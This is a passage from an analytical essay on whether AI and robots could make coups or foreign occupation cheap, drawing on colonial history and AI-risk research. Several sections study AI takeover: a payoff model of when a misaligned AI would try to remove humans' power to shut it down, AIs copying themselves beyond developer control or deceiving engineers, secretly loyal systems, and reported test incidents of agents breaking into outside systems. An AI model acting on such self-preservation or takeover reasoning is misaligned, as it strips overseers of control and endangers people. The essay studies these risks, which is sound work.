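where m is the number of machines one operator supervises, w is how long a machine works on one charge and c is how long it takes to recharge. Suppose that w and c are both two hours. The ruler would need about 95,000 machines, which at $16,000 each would cost $1.5 billion. That is cheap for an occupation, but a $16,000 humanoid cannot yet do a soldier's work.

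The number of operators matters more. With one operator per machine, the ruler would still need 200,000 people, though they could work safely from home. If each operator could run ten machines, the ruler would need 20,000, and at a hundred machines each, 2,000. Remote control therefore reduces casualties, but it reduces labour only if the machines are autonomous enough for one person to run several. Maintenance would add to these totals. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people.

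### Mechanised armies and local information

Replacing soldiers with machines can also leave an occupier knowing less about the people it rules. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, examines 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments usually defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so much less often after the First World War, a change the paper attributes mainly to motor vehicles. Earlier armies took much of their food from the country around them, so soldiers dealt with local people constantly and got to know them. A mechanised army brings its supplies from the rear and travels in vehicles, so its soldiers know less about the population. They punish the wrong people and drive the undecided towards the rebels.

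In Lyall and Wilson's statistical analysis, more mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and governments whose opponents had outside support. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04. The 101st Airborne, which had few vehicles, patrolled on foot around Mosul and got better information than the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division did around Tikrit.

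Both comparisons have problems. Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region, so the 4th Infantry Division may have met more resistance regardless of its vehicles. Nationalism, cheap automatic rifles and foreign aid to rebels also spread in the twentieth century, and their effects are hard to separate from those of vehicles. *It's All the Rage*, a reply published in 2010, disputed that mechanisation explains the outcomes. Governments may also choose machines when they care too little about a war to send many soldiers, so weak commitment could explain both the vehicles and the defeats. The statistical finding is therefore less secure than the mechanism, which fits the RAF's reliance on district intelligence officers in Iraq.

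Robots would take mechanisation to its extreme, since no soldier would meet local people. But AI can also gather information in ways that a tank crew in 2003 could not. A patrol robot could speak the local language, remember every conversation and share it with every other robot. People might still not tell it anything useful, because a villager who informs on a rebel takes a serious risk and wants protection or a reward from somebody he trusts to provide it.

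### What collaborators supply

AI can replace some of what collaborators supply much more easily than the rest.

The political scientist Arash Beidollahkhani argues in the essay *Why Human Informants Still Matter in the Age of AI Surveillance* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI has amplified networks of informers without replacing them. People inform out of belief, fear, rivalry or the hope of a job, and they can report a private joke or explain why two families no longer speak. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran notes that the country's security agencies, despite their cameras, repeatedly urged the public to report "suspicious individuals" during and after the June 2025 war with Israel. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations still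 support the digital system in China.

Those networks are decades old, and a government may keep them simply because they already exist. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* argues that Chinese companies no longer need large numbers of human moderators because AI can now recognise sarcasm, puns and distorted images. The same article reports that only about 7 per cent of Russia's 15 million cameras were connected to AI by May 2026, and that a project to automate media monitoring for Russia's security service failed. Even good software is less useful for finding out what people say only to those they know, which foreign rulers have always found hardest to learn.

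Carrozza and colleagues add that ready-made surveillance systems help most where a government never had networks of informers. A foreign power in a new territory would be in the same position. It might get useful information from AI much sooner than it could build such a network, even if informers would eventually have been better.

Governments can now use some punishments to make people obey without sending police. In 2025 Iranian authorities disabled the mobile phone accounts of journalists and human rights defenders who had criticised the government online, which a clerk or a computer program could have done remotely. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that this cut them off from banking, education and other services, without a court order. To get their numbers back, they had to delete posts, publish statements supporting the government or close their online accounts.

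This is an important exception to Lian's argument, and it will cover more people as they come to depend on digital payments and services. Cutting people off works less well on those who live by cash and farming. It also works less well on crowds, because cutting off a whole city disrupts the economy the ruler wants to profit from. Protests have continued in China, where digital control is most extensive. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, as showing an increase. There might have been more without the surveillance, but many people protested even though they knew the state was watching.

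A local leader can persuade people to cooperate before anyone has to force them, which threats cannot do. Cheap force is a poor substitute if the ruler has to use it against much of the population.

Software can deduct tax from bank payments, but where people use cash, somebody still has to collect the money or goods. Revenue also depends on people continuing to produce and trade. Iran's protests began at Tehran's Grand Bazaar, and a shopkeeper who closes his shop pays no sales tax, even if the ruler can assess it accurately. Robots could break a strike only if they could do the strikers' jobs.

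**Legitimacy.** A collaborator with standing of his own makes foreign power look less foreign, as King Faisal did for Britain in Iraq. AI can write propaganda in the local language, but it cannot give a foreign ruler a local leader's ancestry or reputation. An AI-run office that assesses taxes correctly, answers the same day and never asks for a bribe could still earn some acceptance, especially if people remember corrupt chiefs. But Carrozza and colleagues argue that people may lose confidence in a state that they know is watching and censoring them.

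Iran's government seems to think it needs legitimacy. After killing thousands of people, it pressed some families to say that terrorists had killed their relatives, or that the dead had belonged to the Basij, which would have been pointless if force alone were enough. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said of the dress rules that "you can't create belief in people through force". But his government still depends on millions of people to staff its offices and barracks. It is unclear whether a ruler with enough machines to replace them would still need legitimacy.

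### Replacing the people who can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, like Gartzke, think that rulers are limited by their dependence on people who can refuse. If AI systems loyal to one person could do the work of soldiers, officials and ordinary workers, that limit would disappear. The ruler could then replace even the supporters who had helped him take power.

Forethought describes three ways this might happen. A head of state might insist that military AI obey him personally. The head of an AI company might have systems built to be secretly loyal to him, so that they pass every test and later act on his behalf. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

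The argument depends on demanding conditions:

- AI must surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power.
- It must be able to control robots that fully replace soldiers, at least if the plotters mean to do without human troops.
- For the first two routes, governments and armies must have put such systems to use in important posts.
- The safeguards must fail, for instance because a war or an emergency rushes the decision.

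None of these is certain, and the 2025 report describes AI well beyond what existed that year. Its argument does not depend on a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions (several hundred soldiers each) when other forces stayed out of the way.

That last point makes the argument stronger for a coup than for foreign rule. Staff in ministries, courts and police forces mostly keep working after a coup, but after a foreign conquest they may go home or join the resistance, and the conqueror then needs forces in every district. A small group that commands AI might therefore take over its own state long before any state could govern a hostile country with machines.

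### Whether the machines would obey

Replacing soldiers with AI solves the problem of disloyal enforcers only if the AI is loyal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Both companies had strong reasons to keep control of their agents and employed specialists to do it. A colonial governor who relied on similar agents might know much less about what they were doing.

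Machines may also be more likely than people to fail all at once. Suppose each of 100 human guards has a 5 per cent chance of disobeying an order to fire, and they decide independently. About five will disobey, and the chance that half of them will is practically zero. If the guards are copies of one AI model in the same situation, they may all react alike, so the ruler would face something closer to a 5 per cent chance that all 100 disobey. Human mutinies also spread once soldiers see others refuse, but the ruler usually has some warning.

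A ruler could reduce this danger by buying from several suppliers. Forethought recommends this to democracies because it makes it harder for anyone to take over all of an army's AI at once. But a ruler who cannot build his own systems has to trust whoever does. The supplier provides the updates and spare parts, and might have built the machines to be loyal to someone other than the ruler. A foreign company, or the government behind it, would then replace the chief as the unreliable intermediary.

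Machines that obey the law could also restrain a ruler. Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Robots trained that way might refuse illegal orders more consistently than frightened conscripts. But the ruler will want them trained differently, and as head of the armed forces he may be able to insist on it.

### An AI that commands copies of itself

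A misaligned AI that could use copies of itself would not have to win over soldiers or officials. Copies of one model start with the same training, need no pay and have no families among the population. But the AI could rely on them only if they shared its goals.

Copies of the same AI might not cooperate. If each copy's goal were to complete its own task or keep itself running, it would favour itself over the others. Copies given different work and memories might also come to behave differently. METR, which investigated the OpenAI incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. That is a worrying amount of coordination, but hundreds of agents in the same test did not join in. The incident does not show what the agents' underlying goals were, or whether such a group could stay united for years.

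A misaligned AI that trained a more capable model to govern a territory would also need to make sure that the new model shared its goals, which is the problem its human developers had failed to solve. It could use exact copies of itself instead, but they would be no more capable than it is.

Loyal copies would solve only the problem of enforcement. The AI would still need robots capable of the work and a way to learn what people hid from its cameras. Until machines could mine, manufacture and repair everything it depended on, it would also need human engineers and technicians, who could switch it off or refuse to work. The AI would have to pay, deceive or threaten them, as earlier rulers did with their collaborators.

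## If direct rule were cheap, would an AI or its owners want it?

An AI that could govern people through loyal copies of itself would still need a reason to do so, as would a government or company that owned such an AI.

Direct rule can yield more than informal control, because a ruler who runs the tax office can tax anything, while a creditor gets only the revenues that an agreement assigns to him. It also protects against default, since nobody in the territory has the legal power to cancel the arrangement or elect a government that will. Direct rule is also faster. In 1915 and 1916 the United States pressed two Dominican presidents for financial powers that its own officers could use as soon as they took over.

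Open rule has drawbacks that cheap administration does not remove, such as resistance and war with rivals. People can organise more easily against a foreign governor than against a clause in a loan contract. The ruler also gives up concealment, which matters a great deal to anyone whose influence would end if people noticed it.

### A state with cheap machines

A state can usually buy the oil, food or goods it wants from abroad, so extra revenue is seldom enough reason to conquer anyone. A stronger motive would be the fear that another country's next government might cut off access to a port, mines or chip factories the state relied on. Direct rule would secure a port better than a chip factory, because a captured factory could lose its engineers and foreign suppliers.

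If machines let a state take over a small neighbour in a few days, rivals might have no time to send help. They could still refuse to recognise the conquest, cut off trade and arm themselves, which would harm the conqueror year after year. A state would therefore have most reason to want direct rule over a place if it could not secure what it wanted there by treaty and no strong rival cared much about the place.

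### A small group that commands AI

The heads of an AI company have more reason to want control of the state than the London bondholders who lent to Egypt did. The bondholders risked only their money, but the company's heads live under the government they are trying to influence. It can prosecute them, break up the company or take the AI away, so they have more to fear from a change of government.

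*Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, warns that AI which reliably obeys its operators could produce states that are unaccountable to their citizens and more stable than any earlier tyranny. Whether the operators would try to create such a state depends partly on how secure they already felt. A company head who has friendly ministers and expects the next election to change little has little to gain from a coup, and could lose his fortune and his freedom if it failed. One who expects the next government to nationalise his company has a much stronger motive, and would have to act before that government took office.

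The group would also need to hide its intentions until it was ready. Soldiers, officials and rival companies could still stop it, and an open claim to power would give them a reason to unite. It might therefore prefer informal control for years and then switch suddenly to direct rule, either because it was about to lose that control or because it no longer feared opposition. Some people want office for its own sake and might take it even if informal control were safer and just as profitable.

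### Goals that nothing satisfies

Once a borrower had repaid a loan with interest, most bondholders had no further use for his customs houses. A misaligned AI might always have a use for more resources. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI could always use another computer.

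An AI with a goal like this could lose a great deal if people ever shut it down. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has enough influence to get the computing it wants, but that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that people will shut it down for good. It could try to remove their power to do so. If it succeeded, the yearly risk would fall to 0.01 per cent. If it failed, they would shut it down at once. The attempt is worthwhile for the AI if

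s × V_after > V_before

where s is the chance of success, V_after is the value of its future after a successful attempt, and V_before is the value of its future if it leaves things alone.

| What the AI cares about | V_before | V_after | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every future year equally, without limit | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1% |
| Every future year, but each one 5% less than the year before | 16.8 years | 20.0 years | 84% |
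| Only surviving for 20 years, to collect a debt | 82% chance | 99.8% chance | 82% |

The AI in the first row would gamble on a 2 per cent chance of success. The AI in the second row also has an open-ended goal, but it values the distant future so little that it needs about the same odds as the debt collector. In this example, an AI becomes reckless when it combines an open-ended goal with indifference to delay. Nobody knows whether training would produce a misaligned AI with both traits.

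An AI's fear of being shut down can matter as much as its goal. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. They add that the threat of further punishment would do little to deter an AI that already expected its owner to turn it off. If the chance of shutdown in the example were 50 per cent a year, the AI in the second row would need only about a 10 per cent chance of success, and the debt collector would try at almost any odds.

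A bounded goal does not guarantee that an AI will show restraint. An AI that had to make sure a debt stayed repaid could always reduce the risk a little further by guarding against a bank error, a theft or an unfavourable court ruling.

An AI could remove people's power to shut it down without governing them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that unaligned AIs might copy themselves to computers outside their developers' control, or persuade people to let them own property, make contracts and bring legal claims. An AI that did either could pursue its goal while people went on running their own schools, courts and towns.

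People could still build another AI with different goals, which might compete for the same computers or help to shut the first one down. To prevent that for good, the first AI would have to watch or control every large data centre and chip factory. Its control would be narrow, like the Ottoman debt council's hold on salt and tobacco, but much harder to escape. An AI with no interest in governing could still be dangerous, because if it no longer needed people, it might find it easier to kill or disable them than to supervise them for ever.

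### What people would be worth to a ruler

AI also changes what a ruler gets from governing people. Colonial powers wanted taxes, crops, soldiers and labour, all of which came from the work of the people they ruled. If machines did most of that work, a ruler would gain less from governing people, even as governing them became cheaper.

In the earlier worked example, direct rule of a territory yielded 60 a year and informal control 30. If five-sixths of each yield came from people's work and the rest from a mine, and machines made that work worth 90 per cent less, direct rule would yield 15 and informal control 7.5. If both costs also fell by 80 per cent, to 10 and 1, direct rule would leave the ruler 5 a year and informal control 6.5. The ruler could also fence off the mine, run it with machines and ignore everyone else. If that yielded 10 and cost 2, it would leave 8, more than either form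 of control.

People neglected in this way would govern themselves, but they would lose whatever income the mine had given them. A ruler is more likely to displace people if it wants the land, water or electricity they use. Settler colonies are the closest precedent, because Europeans who meant to farm the land themselves often drove the inhabitants off it instead of taxing them.

Some of the gains from ruling a territory do not depend on its people's labour. A port that controls a sea route may be worth as much as before, whoever loads the ships. A ruler may also want converts or admirers, or hope to remake a society, as French officials in Africa did, and these aims require people to rule. They could keep direct rule attractive after it stopped being profitable, but they are more plausible in a human ruler than in an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers.

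### Would an AI go on trading with people?

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could give a misaligned AI a reason to leave people alone. They begin with a contest between humans and an AI under present law, which gives the AI no rights. If both attack, each gets 1,000 (the units are arbitrary). If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

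A treaty not to fight would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, and the two sides can repeat them. In the model, every exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have taken by attacking.

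The model leaves out discounting, the lower weight that people and perhaps AIs give to later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But an impatient trader would never reach 5,000. If β is the weight of the next exchange relative to this one, endless trade is worth more than an attack only if

3 ÷ (1 − β) > 5,000

so β has to exceed 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day could meet this condition if it gave next year about 80 per cent of the weight of this year. If it traded only once a year, it would need almost perfect patience. The argument therefore works best where trade is constant and an attack would gain little. As an AI became more powerful, it could expect to win more easily and seize more, which would make trade less attractive by comparison.

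Even with contract rights, peace also depends on trust. An AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Even if long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI that puts the chance of a human attack above one half will still attack. Contract rights make peace possible in this model, but mutual attack remains a stable outcome too.

Salib and Goldstein cite two kinds of evidence that trade reduces violence. Research has found less conflict today in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in both cases were human, and none could easily have done without the others. Trade has also given strong powers a reason to use force, as in Britain's war with China in the early 1840s.

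The proposal depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone who is worse than you at a job can make sense if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Hiring the accountant saves her $200, because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

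An AI can copy itself, so it would be short of chips or energy rather than time. It would gain by hiring a person if

h < a

where a is the amount of its scarcest resource that it would use to do the job itself, and h is the amount that it would give up by paying the person. If chips are scarce, h is close to zero, because people don't need AI chips to live. The prime-number AI might then pay people well to look after its servers. But people do need energy. If energy is scarce and the AI can do the job with less of it, h is larger than a. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

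Energy seems the more likely shortage in the long run, since an AI with enough energy, land and materials could build its own chip factories. It would then compete with people for the resources they live on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks comparative advantage will keep people relevant in the short term, but that AI will eventually become too cheap and too widely capable for this to continue. Comparative advantage also means only that some wage would benefit both sides, and that wage may not cover a worker's food and rent.

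Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do plenty of useful work for people, but we can't tell them what to do or what they would get for it. She roughly estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. People sometimes cite ants as a reason to doubt that an AI would trade with us, but an AI could talk to us, so this obstacle would not apply. Even a person with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which might take an AI fewer resources than removing them by force.

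Grace shows that weakness alone does not make trade pointless, and that an AI could become very powerful well before it could do everything people do. But she concedes that people may one day be less useful to AI than ants could be to us.

Communication also makes threats possible. We can neither hire ants nor order them to work, because we cannot communicate with them. Colonial governments could give people orders and punish those who disobeyed, and they often took labour by force. If people remained useful to an AI, it would have a reason to keep them alive, but it might force them to work rather than pay them. Free exchange would also require a reason not to use force, such as that people do the work badly under threat or are able to retaliate.

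### Losing influence without a conquest

People could also lose control while every government, court and election stayed in place. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that states respond to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' taxes, military service and work. If AI replaced most of these contributions, governments would have much less reason to listen. AI could also produce much of the culture people consume, which might make it harder for them to organise. These changes reinforce one another, since companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that increase its role, and those laws increase their profits.

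States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people because they don't depend on the people's labour. It says most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs, subsidies and health care while giving citizens little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that people can lose influence without losing their income, and that strong institutions may protect both.

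This kind of influence is close to informal control, and AI makes it cheaper too. The controllers of Egypt needed a cooperative Khedive, and the Ottoman debt council needed a large staff. A company that ran a government's records, drafted its laws and advised its ministers could influence many decisions at little extra cost. The government would pay for the service, so C_I in the earlier condition might fall below zero. Y_I would rise, because the company would know what ministers knew and could shape their decisions before they made them. A misaligned AI doing the same work could gain the same influence without revealing that it had goals of its own.

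The British monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that went with it. Medieval English kings had a real say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king neither sets the taxes nor decides how to spend them. Earlier kings resisted giving up power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II was deposed in 1688.

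In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, criticises the argument. He says that if people stop earning wages, the income will go to whoever owns the companies and machines, and those owners could use AI to invest it. If AIs earned wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson accepts that this could leave most people with very little power, but he doubts that it would disempower everyone, because a few dozen political and business leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and could agree to stop. He guesses that total human disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

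Davidson's objection is convincing about the leaders but not very reassuring for anyone else. Ownership protects people only while a state enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on shares cannot replace them if a government that no longer needs her takes them. *How to Count AIs* says people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, but these powers have the same weakness, because officials may have less reason to carry out what people decide.

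Davidson also describes how even the leaders might lose control. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs. People prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, and come to think it fair for AIs to spend a growing share of resources on their own aims. Those who object use AI less, start fewer companies and slowly lose their share of the economy. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. Davidson questions whether that condition would last, since developers could use very capable AI to try to correct the misalignment.

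He adds that a gradual process gives people time to notice and respond. But *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that a society whose standards of knowledge have already fallen may fail to recognise the problem or coordinate against it. It also argues that Kulveit and his co-authors assume institutions work well enough to correct their own mistakes.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios treat people as onlookers, because they include feedback that worsens the loss of control but leave out feedback that might slow it, such as strikes, protests and new laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, as did farm labourers in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have more recently gone on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects attempts at serious revolt before people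 accept rule by technology, and thinks the outcome will differ between countries. The European Union's job protection and social insurance might soften the shock, while China's government has tighter control over AI and public debate.

Machine-breaking also shows the limits of resistance. Jedlička acknowledges that its direct effects were often short-lived, but he thinks today's workers may be better placed to organise, because many of those whose jobs are at risk are highly skilled. However, a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. If AI spread first through jobs that people were slow to defend, workers might lose that leverage before they saw a reason to use it.
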